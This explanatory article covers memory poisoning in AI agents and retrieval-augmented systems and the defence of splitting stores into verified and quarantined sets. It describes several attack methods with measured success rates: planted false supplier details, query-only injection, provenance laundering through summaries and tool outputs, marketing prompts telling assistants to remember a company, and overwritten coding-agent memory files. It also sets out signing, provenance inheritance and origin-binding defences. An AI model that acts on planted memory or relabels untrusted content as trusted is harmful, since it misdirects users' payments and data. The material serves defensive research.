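# Separating verified from quarantined content in AI memory and retrieval systems

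## What memory poisoning is and what separation is meant to prevent

Memory poisoning is the planting of content in an AI system's stored memory or document collection to mislead the system when it later retrieves that content. These systems run on large language models, which continue the text they are given. The models keep nothing between conversations, so developers attach a store to them. A personal assistant saves its user's preferences there. An agent, which is a model that can also operate tools such as email or a browser, saves notes on past tasks. Company chatbots look up answers in a collection of documents, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who gets a sentence into one of these stores may influence what the system does weeks later for someone the attacker has never dealt with.

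One defence divides the store into a verified set and a quarantined set. The system can freely recall verified items, either because of their origin or because someone with the authority to approve them has explicitly done so. It keeps quarantined items, which nobody with that authority has vouched for, but excludes them from ordinary recall. "Recall" here means fetching stored text and placing it where the main model can read it.

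### How stored text reaches the model

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's memory as three parts: a persistent store, a write function that uses the model's context to update the store, and a retrieval function that returns some of the store's entries in response to a query. The context is all the text available to the model while it works: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, tool results, and whatever the retrieval function has just returned.

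Many systems build the retrieval function on embeddings. A separate model converts each stored passage $m$ into a vector $e(m)$, a list of some hundreds of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a query $q$ arrives, the system converts it too and scores every passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,m)=\frac{e(q)\cdot e(m)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(m)\rVert}$$

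It then sorts the passages and copies the top few into the context. The agents attacked in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) copied the top three to five records.

No term in this formula depends on who wrote the passage, which channel it came through or whether anybody checked it, so the same words get the same score whether they come from the accounts department or a stranger's website. Attackers also have some advantage, because passages that resemble the question more closely score higher. A genuine contract may mention a supplier's email address only once, while an attacker can plant a passage that is entirely about that address.

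Dash and colleagues list two weaknesses that make it hard for the model to correct for this afterwards. Language models receive instructions and data as one sequence with no structural boundary between them, and they cannot reliably tell which source a sentence came from once several sources share a context.

### A false supplier contact

Suppose a small furniture maker uses an AI assistant with memory for its purchasing. In March, an employee asks it to research a hinge supplier called Norvale. One of the web pages the assistant opens mentions in passing that Norvale now takes orders at a certain email address, which in fact belongs to somebody else. The assistant summarises its findings. Because its developer told it to keep useful facts about business partners, it also saves a note giving that address as Norvale's ordering address. The note stays in memory after the session ends and the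 web page has dropped out of the context.

In May a colleague asks the assistant to send Norvale the order for the next quarter. The system scores its notes against this request, and the planted one ranks near the top because it is about Norvale and ordering. The request doesn't include an address, so the model uses the one in the note and sends the order to the stranger. It may then save a record of sending it, which leaves two notes in the store with the false address.

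Every step in this example worked normally. In ordinary prompt injection, the attacker's text has to be in the context when it does harm. Here a single successful write is enough, and by May neither the page nor the attacker is present. The example is invented, but similar cases have been published. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* (August 2026) reported a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant read hidden text on a web page, stored it as a useful fact and later recommended a fake booking provider. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that misrepresents where a user wants outgoing invoices sent. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may leak all the later ones.

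The note about Norvale entered the store because of a standing policy. Dash and colleagues count four such write channels:

- Explicit instruction. Some text in the context tells the agent to save a thing, and the agent saves it as told. The web page would have had to ask for this.
- Policy in the system prompt. The developer has told the agent to keep relevant or important information, and the model judges what qualifies. This is the Norvale case.
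- Compaction. When the context fills up or a session ends, the agent condenses the history and keeps the summary. An attacker can improve the odds of surviving the cut by repeating the claim, since repetition passes for importance.
- Experience turned into procedure. The agent makes a reusable skill out of a task it has completed. After May, a skill for ordering from Norvale might contain the false address as one of its steps.

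Commands to remember something contain recognisable phrases that a filter can look for. The sentence about Norvale has no such phrases. It is an ordinary business claim, and a filter that reads only the sentence cannot tell that it is false. Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a filter against their own attack, asking it to flag anything that might carry a risk. On one medical agent, it caught 123 of 135 planted queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. On a shopping agent, it caught only 53 of 135 planted queries.

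In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) got no better results by letting a model grade the trustworthiness of what it stores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidate memories, including the harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 memories, all with perfect trust scores, and 54 of them were poisoned. The case for separation starts from these failures. The furniture maker's assistant cannot detect that the address is false, but it could easily have recorded that the address came from a web page nobody at the company had vouched for.

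### How often the attacks work

The best-known result is Dong and colleagues' MINJA attack. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries to a system in which all users share one memory. The aim is to make the agent answer, for example, a question about one patient with another patient's data. The queries lead the agent to produce and store misleading records itself, and the system later retrieves those records as worked examples when the victim asks something similar. For each pair of victim and target, the researchers typically shuffled 15 attack queries among 50 harmless ones and then tested 30 new questions.

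Others usually quote the results as over 95% injection success and over 70% attack success. The averages in the paper are 98.2% and 76.8%. Attack success ranged from 57.0% for an agent working on the MIMIC-III hospital records to 98.9% for a shopping agent, and it passed 70% in three of the six combinations of agent, model and dataset.

These memories began empty or with four harmless records, and the harmless queries mixed in had nothing to do with the victim, so the planted records had little competition when the victim's question arrived. Sunil and colleagues tested the effect of adding competition, again with an agent for clinical records. Starting from an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient under attack, success fell to 6.67% and 0%. It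 rose again to 38% and 27% when the system retrieved ten records per query instead of three, so part of the protection came from poisoned records not ranking in the top three.

That is a large drop, but the experiment was small. It used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. It also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, whereas most current systems use embeddings. In MINJA's own tests, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and on the shopping agent. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison in this way. The total is probably the wrong measure, because a query is protected by the number of legitimate records close to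 it. A store with millions of entries may hold none about a supplier the company has never used before, as was the case with Norvale in March.

Newer measurements on current models fall between the two. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems of different designs with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They appended one poisoned passage to one tool result at the start of a series of tasks, let the agent continue with ordinary work, and counted how many later tasks turned out as the attacker intended. The share of affected tasks ranged from about 8% to 21%, and from 9% to 46% when another model had tuned the planted text to each memory system. When they first filled the memory with about 50 harmless sessions, the attack affected 5.32% of later tasks in the worst of the five systems and none in one other.

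In the same experiment, 45% of that worst system's runs included at least one later task in which the attack succeeded, which is more worrying than the rate per task. The rate per task seems the right measure for a harm like slanted product recommendations, but the rate per run matters more for misdirected payments, because even one is harmful.

Yang and colleagues also found that attacks rarely fail when the poison is written to memory. Four of the five systems stored it in over 95% of runs. Attacks more often failed later. One system stored nearly all of the poison but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, and in most systems about one retrieval in four led the agent to act on it. Copies of the poison increase the exposure. In the memory system A-MEM, roughly two in five of the sessions that retrieved poison got at least some of it from entries written after the original planting,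 like the second note about Norvale. Much of current systems' resistance therefore depends on whether the poison happens to rank high enough to be retrieved.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested memory poisoning on commercial assistants and other systems. The attack got its target memory saved in 24 of 25 trials on ChatGPT-5.4 and in 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study also estimated how often an attack succeeds from planting to effect when the system uses an external memory manager. Attempts to steer a model's answers succeeded 41% to 74% of the time when the later question was close to the planted topic, and at most 1% of the time when it was not. Attempts to steer an agent's actions succeeded 3% to 66% of the time when the topic was close and 0% to 5% when it was not. A planted supplier contact favours the attacker because it comes up exactly when someone wants to contact the supplier.

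Some published attacks rely on conditions that a real system would not meet. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) points to one that works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would stop it. Success rates are also hard to compare because papers define success differently. Dash and colleagues, who report an average of about 50% on two agents, count an attack as successful once the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in the store, while Dong and colleagues count it only when the agent reproduces the malicious reasoning in response to a victim's question.

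### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence that memory poisoning is used in practice comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make AI assistants remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. The prompts sat behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI, and a click opened the reader's assistant with the text already filled in. All the companies were real businesses, and ready-made tools for building such buttons were freely available. Microsoft counted attempts but did not establish how many changed an assistant's memory, and it notes that the effect varied by assistant and over time. Defences that sort content by channel have trouble with this method because the text arrives as though the user had typed it. Security researchers call it laundering when untrusted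 content picks up a trusted label without anyone approving it.

A second case concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Researchers at Cisco found that it loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, where the model gives text the most authority. They overwrote those files through a software package the user had agreed to install, and the agent then recommended storing secret keys in shared source code. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 and told Cisco that users are responsible for vetting what they install. It also said that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script running as that user, which means the poisoned file counted as the user's own. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, said in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that companies tend to treat a memory's permanence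 as a sign of its accuracy.

Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes a criminal campaign in which more than 34 malicious software packages stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and planted altered instruction files for AI coding assistants. Like the Claude Code attack, this one came in through installed software and did not need similarity search.

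By contrast, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that so far mainly security researchers have demonstrated the technique, and that organisations have time to prepare. That seems a fair description of poisoning through an ordinary web page and a later retrieval. The marketers are the main exception, and nobody has shown how much they achieved.

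### Older ideas behind separation

Computer security met this problem long before language models. Its first formal models dealt with confidentiality, that is, with keeping secrets from people not cleared to read them. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, turned the scheme around to deal with integrity, the protection of data and programs from improper influence. He gave every subject (a user or running program) and every object (a file, say) an integrity level. Under his strict policy a subject $s$ may read an object $o$ only if

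$$\text{level}(o)\ge\text{level}(s)$$

and may write to it only if the inequality runs the other way. Trusted programs do not read less trusted data, and less trusted programs do not write to trusted data. If the model that can send orders has a high level and web pages have a low one, the note about Norvale never reaches it.

A purchasing assistant that may not read the web would do its job poorly. Biba also described a softer policy, in which a subject may read lower-integrity content, but its own integrity level then drops to match. Under this policy, the assistant could open the page in March, but it could not write to the verified set or place orders for the rest of that session.

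In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson drew on bookkeeping to divide data into constrained items, which the system guarantees to be valid, and unconstrained items, such as whatever a clerk has just typed in. Only certified procedures may change constrained items. A certified procedure that takes unconstrained input must, for every possible input, either turn it into a valid constrained item or reject it. This is an early form of promotion, the moving of content from the quarantined to the verified set after approval. For example, someone at the furniture maker calls Norvale on the number in a signed contract and confirms or corrects the address, and the result goes into the verified set. The analogy is imperfect because an accounting program can check that the books balance, but no program can check from the text alone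 that an address is Norvale's.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied the most demanding idea in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second can see. For a divided store, let $V$ be the verified set, $Q$ and $Q'$ any two versions of the quarantined set, $x$ a request and $B$ the behaviour to be protected. Noninterference then requires

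$$B(V,Q,x)=B(V,Q',x)$$

If the assistant runs once with the false note in quarantine and once without it, and everything else is the same, the order must go to the same address both times. This requirement is stricter than Biba's rule about reading because it also excludes indirect influence, such as when a quarantined note that the model never sees pushes a verified one off the short list. If it applied to everything the system does, the quarantined set would be useless, because nothing in it could affect the system's behaviour. Designers therefore have to choose $B$. They might let the screen show an employee that an unverified address exists, but require that the address on an order depend only on $V$.

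Goguen and Meseguer's definition can apply to either confidentiality or integrity, depending on whose influence one wants to exclude, and the two are easy to confuse. Integrity requires that poisoned content not steer the system, while confidentiality requires that stored content not leak out. The order sent to the false address violated both, since a planted note determined the recipient and a stranger then learned what the company buys. A system can also fail at one without failing at the other. An assistant with no outside connection can leak little to an outsider but still give poisoned advice, and an assistant with a perfect quarantine may still email a verified customer list to the wrong person because its user asked carelessly. Separating verified from quarantined content primarily protects integrity.

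Separation is also a limited protection, because the label on a verified item records who vouched for it, and that person may have been wrong. If an employee at the furniture maker approves the false address without phoning anyone to check, the assistant will recall it freely, even though the separation worked as designed. Security engineers plan for such failures with defence in depth, the use of several protections that do not all fail for the same reason. Microsoft lists four for its Copilot assistant: filters for known attack patterns, a distinction between user instructions and external content, controls that let users see and delete stored memories, and continuous monitoring. Kasabji, in IT Pro, recommends having a person check irreversible actions, such as payments and contracts, before they happen. This would give the furniture maker another chance to notice that the order was going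 to an address it had never used.

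## Deciding what counts as verified when content is written

When the furniture maker's assistant saved its note about Norvale in March, the system could have used any of three signals to label it, which researchers call content, lineage and origin. Content is the wording of the note. Lineage is its history, which in this case was that the assistant had condensed it from a web page. Origin is the channel the information came through. The software around the model had fetched the page from the open web and could have recorded that without reading the page.

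A content label comes from a filter or model that reads the item and judges how trustworthy it looks. A lineage label comes from a record of the earlier items that the new item drew on. The surrounding software sets an origin label when the item is written, based on whether the text came from the user, an authenticated tool or somewhere else. The main argument for origin labels is that an attacker writes the content and can influence the lineage, but normally can't change the channel through which a web page arrives.

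### Judging the text

Dong et al. and Sunil et al. tried filters that performed poorly. Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that better filters would not solve the problem if they still decide from the stored text and the query alone. An attacker can write a fluent passage that stays close to the query and contains one false claim. Genuine company policies are also fluent and close to the query, so the filter admits both.

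Sharma states this as a theorem about every such filter, which is too strong, since a filter that rejects everything admits no attacks. The argument does work against a filter that lets ordinary statements about supplier addresses through and has no other source for the right address. In an experiment with 15 questions about an invented company's policies, a filter that combined a keyword list, a measure of odd wording and a check for anomalies lowered attack success from 93% to 87% for a single plain false policy. The attack succeeded every time when the text was written to get past the filter.

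### Signing what the system writes

The name SMSR stands for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, and the defence begins with a signature on every write. A server holds a secret key $K$. Whenever the agent saves an item by the approved route, the server computes a tag

$$\tau_i=\text{HMAC}_K(\text{content}_i\,\|\,\text{session}_i\,\|\,\text{time}_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. HMAC-SHA256, the function used here, is a keyed hash: it turns a key and a text into a short string that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. Changing one character of the text makes the old tag wrong. At recall the server checks each tag and drops the items that fail.

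This works very well against an attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have the key, for example because someone misconfigured the company's cloud storage. The unsigned attacks that Sharma tried succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without the defence and 0% of the time with it. The agent still answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly, the same as without the defence.

The furniture maker's own assistant, however, saved the note by the approved route, so the server would have signed the false address. When the poison in Sharma's tests carried valid signatures, attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, about as often as with no defence. Ouyang and Hou (2026) explain in *MemLineage* that no improvement in the cryptography would help, because a summary the agent makes from poisoned sources is still the agent's own work, so its signature is genuine. In their tests, signatures alone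 stopped one of three kinds of memory attack.

Sharma recommends changing the signing key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates every memory signed with the old key. This would hardly work for an assistant meant to keep memories for years unless someone re-signed the old ones.

### Outvoting signed poison

For poison with a valid signature, Sharma adds random omission and a vote. The system fetches the $m$ signed items closest to the query, draws $k$ of them at random, and lets the model answer from those alone. It repeats the draw $n$ times. A judge model sorts the answers into correct, malicious and neither, and the system returns an answer from the largest group. If $t$ of the $m$ items are planted, the chance that a draw contains none of them is

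$$p=\binom{m-t}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

The attacker can only win a majority if planted items turn up in more than half of the draws. With $n$ odd, the success rate is therefore at most

$$\delta=\sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{i}(1-p)^i\,p^{\,n-i}$$

With five draws of five items each from 20 candidates, one of them planted, $p$ is 0.75 and $\delta$ is 10.4%. The measured rate was 8.0% over 450 trials.

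In those trials, the researcher had put the poisoned content into the store beforehand. In a more realistic test, the attacker only conversed with the agent, which stored and signed the resulting poisoned content itself. The attack success rate fell from 65.3% without the defence to 5.3% with it, in 150 trials.

The protection weakens quickly as the number of planted items grows. At the same settings, the bound rises to 40% for two planted items and 68% for three. In a smaller store, with ten legitimate items and three planted ones, Sharma measured 92.7%, which leaves very little protection. The method also needs ten model calls for each question instead of one.

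Correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. These figures come from 80 trials over four configurations. If the trials were evenly split, the drop amounts to one question, so its true size is uncertain. The drop should be larger for facts that the store holds only once, because random omission removes a genuine item as often as a planted one. At the settings above, a lone note with Norvale's real address would be missing from three draws in four.

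The judge is a more serious problem. Sharma uses one because false answers tend to repeat the same claim while honest answers vary in wording, so a minority can win when the system counts identical strings. On one set of 15 scenarios, attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system counted strings and 13.3% when it counted the judge's verdicts. But each scenario came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one. A judge at the furniture maker would have neither, and if it could recognise a malicious answer without them, there would be little need for a vote. Grouping answers that agree in substance might work instead, but these results don't show that it would.

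### How untrusted content gains a trusted label

The signed note about Norvale is an example of laundering. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three routes by which this happens in agents with memory:

- The agent's own summary. The assistant rewrites a web page in its own words, and the note now looks like something the assistant worked out for itself.
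- A trusted tool that echoes untrusted input. The assistant passes the address from the note to the company's address checker, which returns it neatly formatted. The result comes from an authenticated tool, but the attacker chose its content.
- Planted items that seem to corroborate each other. The attacker puts the same false address on three business directories, and a system that counts agreeing sources takes it for well established.

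Researchers have measured the summary route most closely. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had several open models condense observations into memories. They counted a case as laundered when the memory presented outside content as the user's own history, an established procedure or something like a confirmation. In scenarios with banking, travel, Slack and office tools, this happened in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

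The memories often did no immediate harm. With one small model, the attack led to an unauthorised action in only 8% of cases, although the model had laundered 99% of the memories. That system would have done fairly well on a test that looked only for bad actions, even as its store filled up with web content labelled as user history. The prompt behind these figures did not ask the model to keep track of sources. In another condition Xu and colleagues did ask, and the model wrote readable provenance notes into the memory text. Without any further check, attacks on that model in the synthetic scenarios succeeded slightly more often than before, 97% against 87%.

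A source note inside the text is weak because an attacker can write that text. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) compares nine released coding agents. When a conversation has filled the context, five of them turn it into one long string, with ordinary words marking who said what, before summarizing it. Text in a file can imitate those words, and in these five agents, planted approvals appeared in the summary as the user's own instructions in 87% to 100% of trials. The other four keep the speaker's role in a separate data field that text in a file cannot alter, and their rate was 0%. Their summaries often kept the planted sentence too, but attributed it to a document.

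The tests used the agents' real summarising prompts and staged conversations. Each agent had only 15 trials, but the gap between 87% and 0% is too wide to be chance. Dabirsiaghi also tried repairs for agents that flatten the conversation. A standing instruction to beware of injected text stopped roughly 13% to 25% of the laundering, depending on the model. A program that compared the summary's claims about the user with the user's actual messages caught 77%, and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate content. The program did better because it checked the summary against a record the attacker could not edit.

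Summaries also lose provenance when nobody is attacking. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), provenance is usually the first thing lost when an agent consolidates its memory, because the agent merges many episodes with known sources into one summary that lists no sources. A label will soon be lost if the system relies on the model to copy it into each new summary.

### Inheriting the least trusted label

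The usual remedy is a rule for everything the system makes out of something else: a derived item gets the least trusted label among its sources. If $S(d)$ is the set of items that went into $d$, and $L$ gives the level of trust,

$$L(d)=\min_{s\in S(d)}L(s)$$

Xu and colleagues use six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Only a recorded event outside the text, such as a click on a confirmation button, can move an item up, so the words "confirmed by the user" in a memory do not raise its level. The event must also concern the same user, target and kind of action.

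Applied to the furniture maker, the rule gives these labels:

| Stored item | What went into it | Inherited label |
|---|---|---|
| Norvale's ordering address (March) | Employee's request; web page | Web page |
| Record of sending the order (May) | Colleague's request; March note | Web page |
| Skill for ordering from Norvale | The task carried out in May | Web page |
| "Deliveries on weekdays only" | Instruction an employee typed | User |

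The top three all go into quarantine, even though the assistant wrote each of them and an employee's request contributed to each. The rule also covers the three directories, because the minimum level across three web pages is still that of a web page, as it would be across thirty.

The memory system usually can't inspect what happens inside a tool, so labeling a tool's output takes an extra decision. Louck applies the rule when the tool is called, giving its output the lowest label among the arguments and memories passed to it. The address checker received a quarantined address, so its answer is quarantined too. This seems to leave a gap when a tool has its own memory. Suppose the assistant had saved the false address in the company's contacts database in March. In May it looks up "Norvale", a word the colleague typed, so the input is clean and the output counts as trusted. The rule holds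 only if the database kept the address's quarantined label or something had blocked the write in March.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a memory design from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, closes this gap by labelling every tool output as untrusted, including error messages and status text. Ouyang and Hou instead give audited tools a semi-trusted level. The stricter rule is safer, but under it each item from the company's own contract archive gets the same label as text from a stranger's website until somebody approves that item.

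The inheritance rule can quarantine too much when the system records sources coarsely. If the system treats a whole session as one source, it quarantines everything the assistant saves after opening Norvale's web page, including the employee's remark about weekday deliveries. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes labeling each item separately. The system splits the conversation into segments of known origin, extracts candidate memories, identifies which segments support each memory, and labels the memory based only on those segments. The remark about deliveries would then stay verified.

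However, somebody or something has to decide which segments support which memory, and if a model decides, an attacker can try to mislead it. Errors also add up over time. Ouyang and Hou give each link between items a weight for how strongly the older item influenced the newer one, and an untrusted label passes only through links above a threshold. In one test, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link was 30% weaker. The fifth link then weighs about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3, which was safe for a single step, would stop the label from passing through it. They conclude that a system allowing five steps needs a threshold of 0.10 or less. A lower threshold also lets the label pass through links with slight influence, so more harmless notes end up in quarantine.

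The coarse version seems the better default for something like a payment address. It quarantines too much, but then someone only has to give an extra approval, whereas a mistaken attribution can lead to a lost order. The case for it is weaker with user preferences, since losing them is a daily nuisance and poisoning them usually does less damage.

### The argument that only origin holds up

Louck turns the preference for origin labels into a formal claim. The paper's design, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), gives each item a level of authority when the system writes it. Items from untrusted sources cannot justify any action, the agent's own notes can inform an answer, and items from the user or a trusted tool can justify actions such as payments. An item derived from others inherits the lowest level among them. Authority rises only when at least two independent trusted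 sources back the value, or when the user authorises that particular action.

The central concept is malleability. Let $D$ be a defence that assigns each item $x$ a level in the order untrusted, agent, trusted, and let $\mathcal A^*$ be all sequences of the three laundering steps. The defence is malleable if

$$\exists\,x,\ \exists\,\tau\in\mathcal A^*:\quad D(\tau(x))>D(x)$$

A defence is malleable if an attacker can raise an item's level without genuine approval by having the agent paraphrase it, passing it through a tool, planting copies or combining these steps. Otherwise it is non-malleable. A content filter, for example, is malleable if a reworded note gets a better score than the original.

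Three theorems follow, all about one security property: an item of untrusted origin may not justify a consequential action unless it has gone through the approval just described.

- T1: a gate that decides from content, or from a derivation link that depends on content, is malleable and violates the property. The counterexample has three steps: the agent writes an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on it.
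- T2: if the system does not fix the origin at the time of writing, the property fails. Fixing it then is therefore necessary within the model.
- T3: a gate that reads only the fixed origin, and raises authority only by the approval rule, is non-malleable and never violates the property.

Louck established these results with a model checker, a program that works through every state a formal model can reach. The model has only three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two independent sources, and for T3 the checker covered all 3,270 reachable states. A further check extends T3 towards stores of any size by starting from every state that meets a certain condition, reachable or not, and confirming that each possible step preserves that condition. Louck argues by hand that the number of slots makes no difference, so there is no fully mechanised proof for a store of realistic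 size.

The model's limits on what the attacker can do probably matter more than its size. In the model, paraphrasing can change an item's text and derivation link but never its origin, so it can't affect a gate that checks only origin. As Louck notes in the proof, the condition for acting is also the same as the property to be proved. The theorems state the argument precisely, and the checker confirms that no other step opens a way around it. The theorems don't establish whether a real system's origin labels are as fixed as the model's, which is an engineering question.

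### What the benchmark measured

Louck also compared five defences on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scenarios came from twelve business fields and ended in actions such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attacker's action went ahead. The laundering column averages the three routes.

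| Defence | Direct ASR | Laundering ASR | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Tracking that trusts retrieved memory | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin binding (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Content scoring did exactly as badly against laundering as no defence, because Louck's comparison implements each defence as a fixed rule. The content rule allows an action if any supporting item looks harmless or if two items agree, and laundered items meet those conditions. The lineage rule allows an action when the derivation is unclear, so it misses summaries and tool echoes but catches planted corroboration. Against an undefended agent, the attack success rates were 74% and 68% for the two routes that the lineage rule misses, and 61% for planted corroboration. Reducing the 61% to zero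 gives the lineage rule's average of 47% in the table.

So the table's results depend on both how often the models fell for the attacks and what each rule permits. They provide little evidence of how a well-made content detector would perform. Louck got better evidence from a separate experiment, in which a language model scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked an action. The experiment used three models, 81 laundering attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

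| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Laundering ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 20 | 85% | 19% |
| 50 | 89% | 22% |
| 75 | All | 26% |
| 100 | All | 56% |

The only setting that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. At a threshold of 75, the detector blocked nothing legitimate and let through less than half as many attacks as at a threshold of 100. It still missed one attack in four, which is too many for supplier payments, but such an easy reduction could be worth having in front of a stronger check.

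Louck tried a stricter version of the lineage rule that refuses whenever the derivation is unclear. On three models, the success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but the rate for attacks through tool echoes stayed at 74%, because the link to the trusted tool was real. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action whose derivation was unclear. Ouyang and Hou, whose system the lineage rule imitates, report that none of their three attack families succeeded against their own implementation in a test harness with scripted attacks.

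The two results are compatible because one comes from tests in which the links survive and the other from tests in which laundering breaks them. Lineage and origin are also less distinct than their names suggest. TMA-NM also needs a record that a summary came from a web page, or the summary would have no origin to inherit. The practical difference is that TMA-NM's software records which items went into each call, while the other kind of lineage system prompts a model afterwards to identify which items mattered. Louck accepts that a lineage scheme whose links carried fixed origins would be an instance of the same design.

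Another test bears on whether such labels can last in practice. It used Mem0, a widely used memory product that has a language model rewrite and merge what it stores. Louck kept the labels in a separate record that Mem0 could not edit. Attackers succeeded against the undefended agent in half of 96 episodes and against the protected one in none. Both agents carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

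In all these results, "full utility" covers only legitimate actions that trusted sources had corroborated. When a legitimate value came from an untrusted source and was uncorroborated, TMA-NM never let the action go ahead without asking the user. How often that would happen in an ordinary office is unknown. The design restricts only actions, not answers. In May the assistant could still have read the note and told the colleague that Norvale takes orders at the false address, and the colleague could have sent the order by hand.

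### If the label is wrong from the start

All of Louck's guarantees assume that the system labels each channel correctly. Xu and colleagues tested how their own origin-based defence performs when labels are missing or false. With correct labels, no unauthorised high-risk action got through. When they deleted the source labels from 20% of items, there were still none, because the system treats unlabelled items as untrusted, but only 81% of legitimate actions went ahead. False labels did let attacks through. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11.2% of the time when 10% of dangerous actions were marked as less dangerous than they were.

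Software can easily mislabel content as the user's. If it labels everything in the input box "user", it would have put the marketing prompts that Microsoft found into the verified set. Jiang and colleagues trust only what the user types and label pasted text as untrusted. For this to cover the marketing prompts, the interface would have to detect text that a link has filled in and treat it as pasted. No rule about inheritance would have helped in the Claude Code case, because the poisoned file counted as the user's own from the start.

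The comparison between defences also needs some caution, because the benchmark, the attacks and the rules that stand in for rival systems are all Louck's own. TMA-NM also blocked all 1,152 trials of four attacks that other researchers had published, though Louck rebuilt those attacks to fit the same test harness. The row for tracking that trusts retrieved memory represents systems in the style of CaMeL and FIDES, which follow the flow of untrusted data while an agent works. Jiang and colleagues, who have a competing design, point out that the failures in that row concern one configuration and don't show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail the same way. If a developer labelled retrieved memory as untrusted in such a system, the row's 84% and 68% would no longer apply.

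This suggests being strict about which channels count as trusted, but it doesn't make content or lineage a better basis for the label, since both can be wrong even when every channel is labelled correctly. Under the rules of Jiang and colleagues, hardly anything the furniture maker's assistant finds out for itself would be verified when it is written. The verified set would start with what employees had typed. If the assistant had found Norvale's real address in the contract archive, that address would stay in quarantine with the false one until somebody approved it.

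## Dividing the store and limiting recall to the verified set

A label on a stored item has no effect until software refuses to fetch the item because of it. In May, the furniture maker's store holds a note with the false Norvale address, labeled "web page", and the assistant is about to look up where to send an order. Whether the note reaches the model depends on how the company has divided the store and when in the search the division takes effect.

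### Three ways to build the division

The strictest option is to use two databases and give the recall software a login only for the verified one, so that none of its queries can return a quarantined item. A second option is one database with two tables, each with its own index. An index lets the database find similar passages without comparing the query to every passage. The option that takes the least work is one table with one index, where either the application or the database adds a condition to every query that limits the results to verified items.

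| Design | What enforces the limit | What one programming error exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | The login | Items that a faulty write puts in the wrong database | Two systems to run; a promotion between them can fail halfway |
| Separate tables and indexes | Table permissions, if the company sets them | With permissions, misfiled items; without them, the whole quarantined set when a query names the wrong table | Two indexes to maintain |
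| One index, condition added by the application | Each query | The whole quarantined set, through any query that omits the condition | Slower searches or missing results |
| One index, condition added by the database | A policy on the table | The whole quarantined set, if the policy is wrong or recall uses an exempt account | Slower searches or missing results |

The last row describes row-level security, which *HONEYBEE* (2025) notes is built into PostgreSQL and SQL Server. According to a guide on PGXN, the PostgreSQL extension network, the policy covers every query, including those a programmer types by hand while debugging, and a further setting extends it to the table's owner. PostgreSQL's superuser accounts still bypass it, so the recall software must not run under one.

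A separate index does not by itself limit recall to verified content. pgEdge's *Filtering*, a copy of the manual for PostgreSQL's vector search extension pgvector, shows how to build an index over only the rows that meet a condition. This speeds up queries that include the condition, but a query that omits it still searches the whole table.

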